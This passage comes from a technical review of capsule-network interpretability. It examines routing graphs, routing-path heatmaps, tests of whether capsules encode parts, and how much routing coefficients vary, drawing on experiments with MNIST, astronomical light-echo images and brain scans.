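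Their experiments used MNIST and a network like the 2017 one, except that each class capsule had two numbers instead of sixteen. When they varied either number and reconstructed the digit, its thickness and shape changed together. A plot of the two numbers for the whole test set showed overlapping values for the capsules for 1 and 7, 6 and 9, and 3 and 5. They also looked at every error in 1,000 test digits. The correct class had the second-longest capsule in all cases but one, where it had the third-longest. These results describe the class capsules, and the overlaps help explain the mistakes. But none of the experiments showed a coupling coefficient or a path, so the relevance path was supported only by an argument from the equations. Tawalbeh and Oramas later tested paths through capsule networks by masking.

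### Drawing the weighted parse tree

To draw the routing graph for one image, a researcher runs the network on it and saves the coefficients from the last routing iteration. If the coefficients are treated as probabilities, the graph is a weighted parse tree. The 2017 network has 11,520 links, so almost any drawing has to omit most of them, and the rule for choosing which to omit can change the drawing more than the input image does.

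In the earlier example with wholes A and B, three lower capsules cast identical votes for A. A fourth, nearly inactive capsule casts a vote a hundredth as long in the same direction. After three iterations, four reasonable rules give four different accounts of what belongs to A.

| Rule for drawing links to A | Capsule 1 | Capsule 2 | Capsule 3 | Capsule 4 (nearly silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link, weighted by coefficient | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
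| Only links above 0.8 | drawn | drawn | missing | missing |
| Only each capsule's strongest link | drawn | drawn | drawn | drawn |
| Coefficient times length of vote | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.005 |

The threshold removes capsule 3, although its vote for A was the same as those of capsules 1 and 2. A threshold's effect also depends on the number of wholes. If a capsule's coefficients are split evenly, each is 0.5 with two wholes but 0.1 with ten, so a threshold of 0.2 would show all of that capsule's links with two wholes and none with ten.

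Keeping only the strongest link from each part capsule is misleading, because it gives every part exactly one parent whatever the coefficients are. In a ten-class network, a capsule with a weight of 0.109 on the 9 and 0.099 on each of the other digits gets the same line to the 9 as a capsule with a weight of 0.95 on it. Random coefficients would produce an equally tidy tree, so a graph drawn this way is not evidence that the network parses its input, even if it looks like a parse tree.

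Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its vote solves the problem of the silent capsule, but the products no longer sum to 1 for each part, so they aren't probabilities. They are closer to contributions, which are what a reader needs to understand why the network chose A. Graphs of probabilities and graphs of contributions are both defensible, but the reader has to know which one is shown.

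In networks with more than two capsule layers, a path has several links, so one must also choose how to weight the whole path. The natural weight is the product of its coefficients. Two links of 0.6 would each survive a threshold of 0.5, but the path through them carries only 0.36 of the starting capsule's weight. The sum over all paths from a lower capsule to a class is the share of that capsule's weight that reaches the class. This sum is also used to turn the graph into a heatmap.

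### From links to heatmaps

A graph is hard to read if nobody knows what its nodes represent. A heatmap seems to avoid this problem because each primary capsule covers a known patch of the image. A researcher can colour each patch according to where the capsule's routing weight went and leave the viewer to recognise what the patch shows.

Ren, Su and Lu (2019), in *Evaluating Generalization Ability of Convolutional Neural Networks and Capsule Networks*, built an early heatmap method called probability-guided activation mapping. For each lower capsule, they multiply its coefficients by the outputs of the class capsules and add the results over all classes. They then place these values at the lower capsules' original positions, sum over the channels, and resize the map to match the image. The calculation is convenient because it needs only a forward pass and no choice of class. However, the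 map therefore mixes the evidence for all classes, so a bright patch may show evidence that was routed to the wrong class.

Ren and colleagues used the maps to study a difficult task, in which networks trained on single photographs had to name both objects in two photographs placed side by side. On STL10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a capsule network that used the same vote matrices at every position got both objects right in 54% of cases, compared with 33% for a capsule network with separate matrices and 25% for a convolutional network. In eight sample pairs, they judged that the maps for the best network usually covered both objects, while those for the other capsule network covered only one.

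This fits the accuracy figures, but the authors judged the maps by eye, already knowing which network had done better. In one pair, the best network's map barely covered a truck. The authors attributed this to the network not having learned enough, since it was right on only 75% of single photographs. If they read a map that covers the object as evidence that the network works well, and a map that misses it as evidence that the network has not finished learning, no map could have counted against the method.

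Routing path visualization is a more developed method that produces a separate map for every capsule, showing how much of each image region the network routes to that capsule. Amanjot Bhullar developed it in a 2020 thesis at the University of Guelph, using what Bondarenko and colleagues describe as a convolutional capsule network based on the 2017 architecture. *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization* (Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues, 2026), the abstract of a paper first published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, brought the method to a wider audience.

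Using coefficients alone, the calculation can be written as

Mₖ(x) = Σⱼ cⱼₖ Mⱼ(x)

where Mₖ(x) is the brightness of region x in the map of capsule k, and the sum runs over the capsules j in the layer below. In the lowest capsule layer, a capsule's map is 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats. One lower capsule covers an ear and another covers some grass. A layer with two capsules, X and Y, sits between them and the two class capsules. The ear capsule sends 0.8 of its weight to X and 0.2 to Y, and the grass capsule sends 0.4 to X and 0.6 to Y. X sends 0.9 of its weight to "dog", and Y sends 0.3. In the dog map, the ear's brightness is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and the grass's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the ear stands out, as one would hope. In the cat map, the values are 0.22 for the ear and 0.46 for the grass, because the weight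 leaving each region must sum to 1 over the two classes.

If "dog" is the only capsule in the last layer, both X and Y must pass it all their weight. The ear's brightness becomes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the grass's becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The map is flat for every image and every set of learned weights, because all the routing weight ends up at "dog". Any contrast in such a map must come from something other than the coefficients, most obviously the capsules' activity. If the ear capsule has length 0.9 and the grass capsule 0.1, multiplying by length makes the ear nine times as bright as the grass, although the coefficients alone make them equally bright.

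The usual comparison is with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for convolutional networks from *Grad-CAM* (2016). It computes the gradient of the score for one class with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, in other words how fast the score would change if each feature changed slightly. It averages these gradients over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, then computes

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

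where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result highlights the places where features that raise the score are active.

Grad-CAM derives its weights from the output itself, which is an advantage for faithfulness. If the score does not depend on a feature, that feature's gradient is zero, whereas a coupling coefficient can be large even when the vote it multiplies is negligible. However, a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change to the features, and the score may respond differently when a whole region is removed.

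Safdari (2026), in *Showing AI's Work*, describes routing path visualization as a way to see whether the network in the cat-and-dog task used the nose and ears or something less useful, such as grass. Michael Czomko, who ran many of the tests, told Safdari that the method can locate specific pixels where some other methods only point to a general area. But Czomko compared routing maps of capsule networks with Grad-CAM maps of convolutional networks, so a sharper map could come from either the network or the method. A better comparison would apply both methods to the same capsule network. This should be possible because Grad-CAM needs only convolutional features and a score with a gradient, and the length of a class capsule is such a score.

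### Light echoes and bright stars

The most detailed published use of routing path visualization is in astronomy. When a star explodes, some of its light reflects off interstellar dust and reaches Earth later than the direct light, sometimes by centuries. Astronomers look for these faint light echoes by subtracting two images of the same patch of sky taken on different dates, which removes most things that have not moved. One astronomer had spent a year examining more than 13,000 such difference images from the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope and found echoes in 22.

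Bhullar, Ali and Welch (2022), in *A Package for the Automated Classification of Images Containing Supernova Light Echoes*, cut those 22 images into squares of 200 by 200 pixels and selected 350, half of them with echoes. They trained a capsule network on 250 and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The main network has capsule layers of 24, 8 and 1 capsules above its convolutional capsules, and it classifies an image as containing an echo if the final capsule is longer than 0.5. They give its test accuracy as 90%, although their tables show that it classified 46 of the 50 images correctly, or 92%. This is a good result for a network with about 217,000 weights and such a small training set.

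Bhullar and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with 5,984 weights and only three capsules in the next-to-last layer. It classified 45 of the 50 test images correctly. In the routing maps, one capsule seemed to respond to light echoes, another to a mixture of light echoes and image artefacts, and the third to the patterns that bright stars leave when the two images do not line up perfectly. They inferred that a bright star could cause a false detection in this network, since it would activate the star capsule, whose output would have to go to the light-echo capsule in the last layer.

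This is the best case for the method. Accuracy alone would not have shown that two networks with nearly equal scores had learned different things, and the map led to a specific, testable prediction. It also used the part of the network where the coefficients can carry information, since each lower capsule's weight could be divided among three capsules in different ways.

The last layer has a single capsule, so the softmax sets every coefficient there to 1 for every image. Bhullar and colleagues note that this capsule's map is the sum of the maps in the layer below. They do not conclude that, with standard routing, a sum of coefficients alone would be flat. Their published maps are not flat and, in the main network, closely follow the echoes, so the contrast must come from capsule activity or some other weighting. These maps may accurately show where the network found something, but they are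 not evidence that the routing coefficients explain its answer.

The maps in this network are also limited in sharpness. They measure 29 by 29 pixels, and each convolutional capsule receives input from a 21 by 21 patch of image pixels, so the maps can show an arc across the square but not single pixels.

For the main network, all eight capsules in the next-to-last layer seemed to respond to features related to echoes, and Bhullar and colleagues concluded that this network was less likely to raise false alarms. They then ran it on all the difference images, using the brightest pixels in the map to choose candidates. It selected 1,646 images, which took two hours to check by hand, and one of them contained echoes that the year-long search had missed. But about 40% of the candidates were bright stars. The main network thus made the mistake that the smaller network's maps had suggested the smaller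 one would make, even though its own maps had looked clean. Bhullar and colleagues explain that a star's pattern can span 1,000 pixels, while the network processes 200 at a time. This may well be right, but a handful of test maps could not have revealed it.

Classifying images by the map also tests, unintentionally, how closely the map follows the network's decision. An image counted as a candidate if any pixel in its map exceeded 0.00042. On the 350 squares, this rule raised no false alarms but found only 44 of the 175 squares with echoes. The length of the final capsule, by contrast, had identified 23 of the 25 echoes in the test set. These figures show that the map is often dim even when the network confidently detects an echo. They do not show that the map is wrong, because a lower threshold would find more echoes.

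*Creating Effective Training Sets for Machine Learning Package ALED* (Mulyk, 2024) found a larger gap. Mulyk retrained ALED, the light-echo software, for images from the Dragonfly Telephoto Array, and treated the value of each map pixel as the probability that the pixel belongs to an echo. In one version, the retrained networks misclassified about 4% of the squares in their own test sets. But when Mulyk applied the 0.00042 threshold to the maps for a separate collection, nearly every square was flagged, including all 70 that contained only look-alikes and 99% of the 220 with plain background. Different test images could explain some of this, but hardly all of it. More likely, the brightness of the maps has no fixed scale and changes when the network is retrained. In any case, a pixel value of 0.00042 is not a probability of 0.042%, since the rule treats it as a sign that an echo is present.

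In the Dragonfly images, the maps highlighted the areas around bright stars, which seemed to be the main source of false alarms. The maps alone could not show whether the stars were responsible, but Mulyk came close to testing this by locating the stars in a catalogue, setting every pixel in a circle around each one to zero, and retraining the network on the altered images. The failure rate was 5.7%, compared with 5.4% with the stars left in, and masking the stars in the test images as well brought no significant improvement. The stars may have mattered less than the maps suggested, or a black disc may be as confusing as a star. The second explanation is plausible because the telescope images used for the original software already had their saturated stars masked, and the small network's star capsule responded to what was left around them.

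### The skull outline in brain scans

The Guelph team has also applied the method to a capsule network that classifies brain tumours by type from magnetic resonance images. Safdari reports that the maps sometimes highlighted the skull outline as well as the tumour, and sometimes suggested that the network was using the position of the scan slice. The team suspects that the network learned a shortcut. If one type of tumour appeared mostly in training slices from a certain height, the network could do well by recognising the height and relying little on the tumour itself.

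Networks do learn shortcuts of this kind, and a doctor would want to know about one. Nobody expected or wanted to see the skull, so the map has more in its favor than plausibility. An explanation that suggests a flaw in the model deserves a little more trust than one that makes the model look good, though both can be wrong for the same reasons.

The skull is a strong edge on a dark background, so capsules that cover it are probably active in every scan. Routing has to distribute their weight among the class capsules, even if those all stand for tumour types. In that case the skull would appear bright in the map, and could even be the brightest region, when it contributes equally to every type and so has no effect on the choice between them. Comparing the maps for all the tumour types would be a quick first check of whether the skull contributes more to the predicted type than to the others.

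Inferring the slice position from a heatmap takes another step, because the position is a property of the whole scan rather than of any one region. A person has to guess that the highlighted outline matters because its shape reveals the slice's position. The network might instead be responding to bone thickness, or to a difference between scanners that shows up at the edge of the head.

To test for the shortcut, the researchers would have to change the scans and see whether the predictions change. They could remove the skull and compare the effect with removing an equally large area elsewhere. They could also put the outline from one patient's scan around the brain from another. This avoids giving the network an image with a hole in it, though the join might cause other problems. To test slice position, they could collect scans in which each tumour type appears equally often at every height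 and see whether accuracy falls. Until a test like this is done, the shortcut is a good hypothesis. If swapping the outline changes the predicted tumour type while the tumour stays the same, the shortcut is real.

Bhullar and colleagues found that routing maps can precisely localise the predicted class even though the networks learned only from image labels. This makes the maps useful for finding objects, as the recovered light echo shows. But a map that covers a dog is only a plausible explanation of the prediction, because a map of where the lower capsules are active would often cover the dog too. One useful test would be to redraw the map with all the coefficients set equal and the capsule activity unchanged. If the new map still picks out the dog, the routing added little to the original. Bhullar and colleagues are suitably careful in their abstract, where they write only that the maps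 can help people "speculate how the network makes a prediction". Bhullar went further in the interview with Safdari, saying that the maps help show "what it was actually looking at".

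## Whether individual capsules stand for parts

A routing graph can be interpreted only if its nodes have stable meanings. Researchers have looked for these meanings mostly in the class capsules, because the reconstruction network can convert those capsules back into images.

### Changing one number at a time

In the standard test, a researcher runs the network on an image, such as a 5, and takes the sixteen numbers of the class capsule for 5. The researcher then changes only one of them and passes the altered capsule to the reconstruction network. Repeating this with a range of values for that number produces a strip of pictures. If the strokes get thicker along the strip and nothing else changes, the number seems to encode stroke thickness.

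Sabour and colleagues used this test in 2017, varying each dimension between −0.25 and 0.25 in steps of 0.05. They found that some dimensions changed stroke thickness, skew or width, while others changed only one piece of a digit, such as the tail length of a 2 or the loop size of a 6. They also reported that some dimensions combined several global changes, and they labelled two of their six published strips "scale and thickness" and "width and translation". Later work sometimes dropped this qualification. For example, *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) calls the representation disentangled and says each capsule dimension represents one property of the digit.

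The localised changes are a problem for reading the routing graph as a parse tree. In a parse tree, the tail of a 2 would be its own node, linked to the node for the 2, but the 2017 network stores the tail's length as a number inside the capsule for the whole digit. Some primary capsule may also detect the tail, but this test cannot find it, because the network cannot produce an image from a single primary capsule.

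Tawalbeh and Oramas thought the 2017 range of ±0.25 was arbitrary. They ran the whole dataset through the network and recorded the smallest and largest values in the class capsules, which were −0.55 and 0.5 for MNIST and −0.6 and 0.6 for SVHN. They set each dimension to twelve values across that full range. For the digits 1 to 4, changing one dimension altered rotation and thickness together, and the same dimension could encode different features for different digits. They saw similar mixing with EM routing. In two newer capsule networks, the 2017 range produced barely visible changes, while the wider range rotated the 1 and the 6 and deformed the 9. A narrow range can therefore make a dimension look simpler or less important than it is.

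A wide range can create capsules that the network would never produce. If a class capsule has length 0.95 and one of its numbers is 0, setting that number to 0.5 increases the length to 1.07, but squashing keeps every real capsule shorter than 1. The reconstruction network never saw such a vector in training, so its drawing may not mean much. Tawalbeh and Oramas partly addressed this by repeating the test with a separate interval for each digit. The capsule for 6, for instance, only takes values between −0.1 and 0.47. Some dimensions still changed rotation and thickness together, and others changed both intensity and shape. Since Sabour and colleagues had also seen mixtures in their narrow range, extreme values are probably not the main cause of the mixing.

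A dimension means different things for different digits, as expected when each class capsule has its own vote matrices and its own weights into the reconstruction network. Nothing in training ties the seventh number of the capsule for 2 to the seventh number of the capsule for 9. Naming the dimensions would therefore take 160 labels for ten digits, many of them compound.

A capsule can also mix properties across its dimensions without losing information. Suppose a digit has rotation r and thickness t, and its capsule stores a = r + t and b = r − t. Raising a by 2 while b stays the same increases both rotation and thickness by 1, so a can't be labelled as just one of them, and neither can b. A later layer could still recover both properties exactly, because r = (a + b)/2 and t = (a − b)/2. The wider-range test is therefore good evidence against labelling single dimensions, but weak evidence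 against the claim that capsules encode pose.

Quetscher, Kaufmann and Frochte, in *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding their Potential of Explainability and Image Rankings*, found labelling dimensions too tedious for a network with 26 classes of handwritten letters, so they decoded whole class capsules instead. For one image of a B, the capsule for B had length 0.46 and decoded into a lowercase b, while the capsule for H had length 0.59 and decoded into a lowercase h. The input could be read as either letter. These pictures are easy to understand, but the reconstruction network also filled in strokes that were missing from the input. A picture of a complete b may therefore show what a typical b looks like more than what the capsule network detected in the image.

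Quetscher and colleagues' other experiment came closer to identifying parts. They turned an R into a K by hand in eleven steps and measured the lengths of both class capsules at each step. Between the sixth and seventh images, the R capsule's length fell from 0.91 to 0.32 and the K capsule's rose from 0.48 to 0.91. They concluded that the top line and the closure of the loop were decisive. This is useful evidence about which strokes affect the answer, but it doesn't show that any lower capsule stands for those strokes.

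### The same test on ordinary networks

If meaningful dimensions come from routing, an ordinary convolutional network should not have them. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) tests this with three convolutional networks. Each has a reconstruction network and produces 160 numbers before its output, the same number as the ten class capsules combined.

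The simplest network reconstructed the image from all 160 numbers, and changing one number had little recognisable effect on the image. In the next, Gu and colleagues divided the numbers into ten groups, one per digit, and set all but the correct group to zero before reconstruction, as in a capsule network. Changing a single number then altered the shape of the digit. The changes became clearer when they added the squashing function, which made the network equivalent to a capsule network without routing.

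They also measured how many of a capsule's numbers respond to one kind of change. For rotation, they rotated an image by several angles, recorded the correct class's vector each time, and calculated the variance of each number. If p_d is the share of the total variance that belongs to dimension d, the compactness score for a capsule with sixteen dimensions is

Σ_d p_d · log(16 · p_d)

The score is zero if all sixteen numbers vary equally. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.8 if only one varies, and about 0.7 if one has half the total variance and the others share the rest equally.

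| Network | Rotation | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, plain reconstruction | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Convolutional, reconstruction by class | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 |
| The same with squashing | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.3192 | 0.0146 |
| Capsule network with dynamic routing | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 | 0.0026 |

Routing lowered the score for all four of these changes and for the two kinds of shear that Gu and colleagues also tested. The meaningful dimensions in the 2017 strips therefore seem to come from squashing and from reconstructing the image from one class at a time. Even the capsule network's best score, 0.0464 for vertical shifts, is less than 2% of the formula's maximum. Scores this low are hard to reconcile with the idea that each dimension represents one property.

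### Images that a capsule network prefers

The tests so far depend on the reconstruction network, so they may reveal more about it than about the capsules. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2019), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, avoided this dependence by using activation maximisation, which repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise a trained network's score for one class. The resulting image shows what the network responds to most strongly.

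Punjabi and colleagues made 100 such images of a 6 with a capsule network and 100 with a convolutional network. The capsule network's images all had a closed loop at the bottom and a curved tail above it, while the convolutional network's had only vague oblong shapes in the lower half. For the digit 1, the convolutional network mostly produced vertical lines, and the capsule network's images were more varied and more like handwriting. The researchers concluded that capsules capture more of what defines a digit.

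This supports the claim that the class capsules represent whole digits. However, unlike the convolutional network, the capsule network had been trained to reconstruct its input. When Punjabi and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from the capsule network, its images became noisy and much harder to recognise. They acknowledge that it would be valuable to compare it with a convolutional network that has a reconstruction loss.

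They also studied how much of the capsule's space the network uses by applying principal component analysis to the class capsules for all the test images. This analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Without the reconstruction loss, most of the variation lay in one or two directions. A strong reconstruction loss spread it over many more, and routing added only a little to this. Error rates on MNIST were consistent with this result. The network with neither component misclassified 0.34% of test images, the one with routing alone 0.39%, and the one with routing and a strong reconstruction loss 0.28%. These differences are tiny, since 0.05% of the test set is five images.

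Punjabi and colleagues consider it a success when variation is spread over many directions, whereas Gu and colleagues prefer it to be concentrated in a few numbers. The two measures are compatible because the first covers all the differences among the test images, while the second covers the response to a single kind of change. A capsule with sixteen dimensions, each encoding a different property, would do well on both.

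In a last experiment, Punjabi and colleagues took one digit and scaled, shifted, rotated or thickened it by hand. They found the main directions in which its class capsule moved, changed the capsule along the second of these, and searched for an input image that would produce the altered capsule. This worked fairly well for size, vertical position and thickness, but less well for rotation. When they tried to rotate a 2 in one direction, its tail turned while the top stayed almost still, perhaps because the training set contains few strongly rotated digits. They concluded that capsules encode instantiation parameters, but that changing one parameter may require changing several of the capsule's numbers together. This conclusion fits the r + t example and is probably the most accurate description of what class capsules contain.

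### Pose matrices and activations under EM routing

Networks with EM routing should be easier to interpret, because their capsules keep activation and pose separate. Bondarenko and colleagues tested both outputs in a network trained on MNIST. The network had a layer of primary capsules, two intermediate layers and a layer of class capsules, and classified 97% of the test digits correctly.

Bondarenko and colleagues took one image of each digit and varied each entry of the class capsule's pose matrix by up to 0.3 in either direction. Some entries changed several features of the digit at once. Others controlled a local stroke, such as the curve at the top of a 7, the length of the bottom curve of a 5, or how open the top of a 4 was. If the matrix described only position and orientation relative to the viewer, no entry should open or close a 4. They therefore consider the word "pose" misleading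 and prefer "instantiation parameters". The entries' meaning seems to depend heavily on the dataset. Here, too, the capsule for the whole digit encodes the strokes as numbers.

Their study of activations matters more for the routing graph because it includes the lower layers. For each of the 32 capsule types in each of those layers, they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its activation over the test images of each digit. A type that detected closed loops should be more active on average for 0, 6, 8 and 9 than for 1 and 7.

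Bondarenko and colleagues found no such pattern. In the class layer, the capsule for the correct digit had the highest mean activation, as expected in a working classifier. In the second intermediate layer, each of the 32 capsule types had almost the same mean activation for every digit, and the same was true in the layers below. Among the primary capsules, the means stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. If these values are read as probabilities that a part is present, they give almost no information about which parts an image contains. They concluded that activations alone are a poor basis for explaining predictions.

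Each capsule type appears at many positions, though, and averaging over them hides the difference between a loop at the top of a 9 and one at the bottom of a 6. Short edges and curves occur in every digit, so a capsule for one of them could have the same mean for all ten classes and still be a good detector. The network could also distinguish parts mainly by their poses. But a capsule type for something as distinctive as a closed loop should still have stood out in the averages, and none did. The study covers one implementation, which did not match the original network's performance, so a better-trained network might give a different result.

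Tawalbeh and Oramas checked whether different digits use the same primary capsules, since a real part should belong to several wholes, as a long slanted stroke belongs to both 1 and 7. They used the coupling coefficients to select the ten most relevant primary capsules for each digit. With dynamic routing on MNIST, 1 and 7 shared four of their ten, 3 and 5 shared three, and 0 and 9 shared only one. Digits that look alike tended to share more capsules, as one would expect if the capsules stood for strokes.

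Other results fit the parts interpretation less well. The shared capsules were much less active than those that belonged to a single class, so the most active capsules behaved more like detectors for a particular digit than like reusable parts. With EM routing, 5 and 7 shared three capsules, while 6 and 9, which both have a loop, shared none, possibly because the loops are in different places. The selection of capsules also relies on the coupling coefficients, and a high coefficient does not guarantee that a capsule matters.

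### Measuring spatial overlap

Tawalbeh and Oramas also tried to measure the part-whole relation directly, using a five-step test. If a primary capsule represents part of the object that a class capsule represents, the two should respond to overlapping regions of the image.

1. Run the network on an image and use the coupling coefficients of the predicted class to select the 200 most relevant primary capsules.
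2. For one of these capsules, pass only its activity forward, and calculate how strongly the resulting prediction depends on each pixel. This gives a heatmap for the part.
3. Make a heatmap for the class capsule.
4. Binarise the class heatmap, which means keeping only the pixels above a threshold. These pixels form a mask.
5. Calculate the share of the part's relevance that falls inside the mask.

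If h(x) is the part's relevance at pixel x and M is the mask, the score is

Σ_{x in M} h(x) / Σ_x h(x)

If a part has 10 units of relevance and 3 of them lie inside the mask, it scores 30%. The table below gives the mean percentage scores for primary capsules taken one at a time.

| Images | Dynamic, threshold 0.1 | Dynamic, 0.25 | Dynamic, 0.5 | EM, threshold 0.1 | EM, 0.25 | EM, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
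| MNIST | 31 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| SVHN | 60 | 26 | 6 | 52 | 19 | 4 |
| CelebA | 44 | 18 | 4 | 52 | 19 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73 | 33 | 5 | 50 | 13 | 1 |

Most of these scores are low, which Tawalbeh and Oramas take as a sign that capsule networks may not encode part-whole relations effectively. The scores drop from left to right partly because a higher threshold shrinks the mask that the relevance can fall within.

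They caution that overlap scores of this type favour smooth, continuous maps, while both kinds of heatmap have only a few scattered bright pixels. Two capsules could respond to the same stroke and still get a low score because their bright pixels do not coincide.

Tawalbeh and Oramas merged the heatmaps of all 200 primary capsules by keeping the highest value at each pixel. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the merged maps covered much more of the object, as they should if the capsules represented complementary parts. But with dynamic routing and a threshold of 0.1, the scores fell from 73% to 62% on CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 33% on CelebA, because the merged maps covered areas that the sparse mask left out. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether the parts make up the object.

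The scores also need a baseline. If a mask covers 30% of the image, relevance scattered at random will score about 30%, so how far the 31% for MNIST is above chance, if at all, depends on the size of the mask. Differences in mask size might also explain why CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four sets for capsule networks, has the highest score in the table.

Even a perfect overlap score would not establish a part-whole relation. A primary capsule that responded to the entire digit could overlap completely with the class capsule without standing for a part. A mouth drawn above the nose overlaps with the face as much as one drawn below it, although capsules are supposed to distinguish the two. Overlap may not even be necessary, because the class heatmap marks the pixels that affect the prediction most, and these need not cover the whole object. If a network tells men from women mainly by the jaw,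 a capsule for the nose will fall outside the mask, even though a nose is part of a face.

The overlap experiment therefore does not support the claim that primary capsules stand for parts, but it is only weak evidence against that claim. A more direct test would compare the capsules' heatmaps with human-drawn outlines of eyes, noses and mouths, which exist for some CelebA faces.

### Specialisation without labels

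In the 2017 network, labels determine what each class capsule stands for, but no labels specify what the lower capsules should represent. *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better* (Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo, 2018) examines what happens when the top layer is also trained without labels.

In one experiment, the 2017 network was given sixteen unlabelled capsules in place of the ten for digits, and trained only to reconstruct its input from all of them. The reconstructions were good, but the capsules did not specialise. All sixteen contributed a little to every picture, leaving one out made hardly any difference, and changing one number in a capsule produced small edits scattered around the digit. The routing weights were similar for all the capsules, so routing no longer selected among them. Agreement between votes was evidently not enough to give the capsules separate roles.

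Rawlinson and colleagues restored specialisation by making the capsules compete. For each image, they ranked the sixteen capsules by the routing weight they received and kept roughly one fully active and two partly active. They also boosted capsules that rarely came first, so that none would go unused. Changing one number now skewed the digit, thickened its strokes or closed a loop. Specialisation also helped with unfamiliar images. A separate classifier reached 90% on affNIST using the sparse capsules and 61% using the dense ones, though both times the classifier was trained on capsule outputs for affNIST images.

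A sparse capsule seemed to cover a family of similar shapes rather than a single digit, since changing one number in its output could turn a 3 into a 5 or a 6 into a 2. These are shapes of whole digits, and the experiment provides no evidence that the lower-level primary capsules had come to represent strokes.

Rawlinson and colleagues predicted that the same failure would affect the hidden layers of deeper capsule networks, where no labels assign roles, and that EM routing would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. Bondarenko and colleagues later found nearly identical activations in their intermediate layers. These are consistent with the prediction but don't prove it, because low-level parts that occur in every digit would also produce similar averages.

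Other networks trained without labels have done better, at least at finding whole objects. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) reports that each of twenty hidden capsules learned to generate a specific kind of object. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), the set of active object capsules was a very good indicator of an image's class on MNIST and SVHN, but a weaker one on CIFAR-10, where the model could not represent the backgrounds.

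The best evidence that routing helps capsules stand for parts comes from *3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018), which describes a network that reconstructs three-dimensional objects from sets of points. Its capsules learned without labels to specialise in local regions of an object, although these regions did not always match the parts marked by human annotators. Replacing dynamic routing with a simpler layer made the reconstructions worse and spread each capsule's points across the whole shape. This contrasts with the results on digits, possibly because each capsule in this network has to produce its own piece of the object. The result is encouraging for capsules in general, but it is weak evidence about the primary capsules of an image classifier, which never have to reconstruct anything on their own.

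A network can also learn parts without labels from motion, since the points on a rigid part move together. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (Sabour, 2025) presents FlowCapsules, a network that learns its primary capsules from pairs of successive video frames. Each capsule has a shape, a pose and a depth, and the network must use them to predict how the first frame turns into the second. Every capsule produces a mask, so Sabour could compare the masks with the true outlines of the parts by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. She did this for moving geometric shapes and for people exercising. In one example, the network found a triangle that had the same colour as the background. The training task for FlowCapsules requires the primary capsules to represent parts, unlike the task for the 2017 classifier.

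## Whether the links change with the image

A capsule for a closed loop should link to the capsule for 6 when the image shows a 6 and to the capsule for 9 when it shows a 9. If its links are the same both times, the graph describes the network rather than the image. Researchers can test this without knowing what any capsule stands for, by running many images through a trained network and measuring how much each routing coefficient varies.

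### Comparing links with perfect routing

Mitterreiter and colleagues ran this test on 121 network architectures, 81 on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. They used dynamic routing but changed the lower part of the 2017 design by using a deeper stack of convolutions. This produces far fewer primary capsules (16 in the smallest networks), and each covers the whole image. For affNIST, they trained the networks on ordinary digits placed at random on a larger canvas and stopped training when accuracy on ordinary digits reached 99.2%.

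Their measure starts with the standard deviation of each coefficient across all the images. To judge whether a value is large, they compare it with what they call perfect routing, in which a lower capsule always gives all its weight to one of the n higher capsules and chooses each of them equally often. Each coefficient is then 1 on a fraction 1/n of the images and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is

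√((1 − 1/n) / n)

which is 0.3 for n = 10. They divide each measured standard deviation by this value and average the results. A ratio of 0 means that the links never change, and a ratio of 1 means that they vary as much as under perfect routing. Multiplying the ratio by the number of higher capsules gives an effective number of targets.

Their main example has five capsule layers, with 16 capsules in each of the first four and ten class capsules at the top. They trained ten copies and measured the links on affNIST.

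| Routing layer | Living capsules in the layer above | Ratio to perfect routing | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

The last column matches the ratio times the number of living capsules in the layer above, so dead capsules do not count as possible targets. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing is almost static, because in the middle layers a capsule's route is mostly settled once the capsule is active. They attribute the greater variation in the last layer to the labels.

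The effective number is hard to interpret as a count. A capsule that switched evenly between two of ten parents, giving each its full weight in turn, should score 2 but would score 3.33. Its two active links would each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other eight would have 0, which gives 2 × 0.5 / 0.3. By that standard, the last routing layer varies slightly more than an even switch between two digits. The second routing layer's score of 1.72 is about what a capsule would get by choosing one parent on 90% of images and another on 10%. "Almost static" is a fair description of the middle layers, but too strong for the first and last.

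The links varied less on CIFAR-10. In a five-layer network with 32 capsules in each lower layer, the ratios ranged from 0.19 to 0.27. The best network with a single routing layer, which classified 78% of the photographs correctly, had a ratio of 0.06. Its effective number of targets was 0.62, which can't be a literal count because every capsule sends its weight to at least one target.

### Parts with only one possible parent

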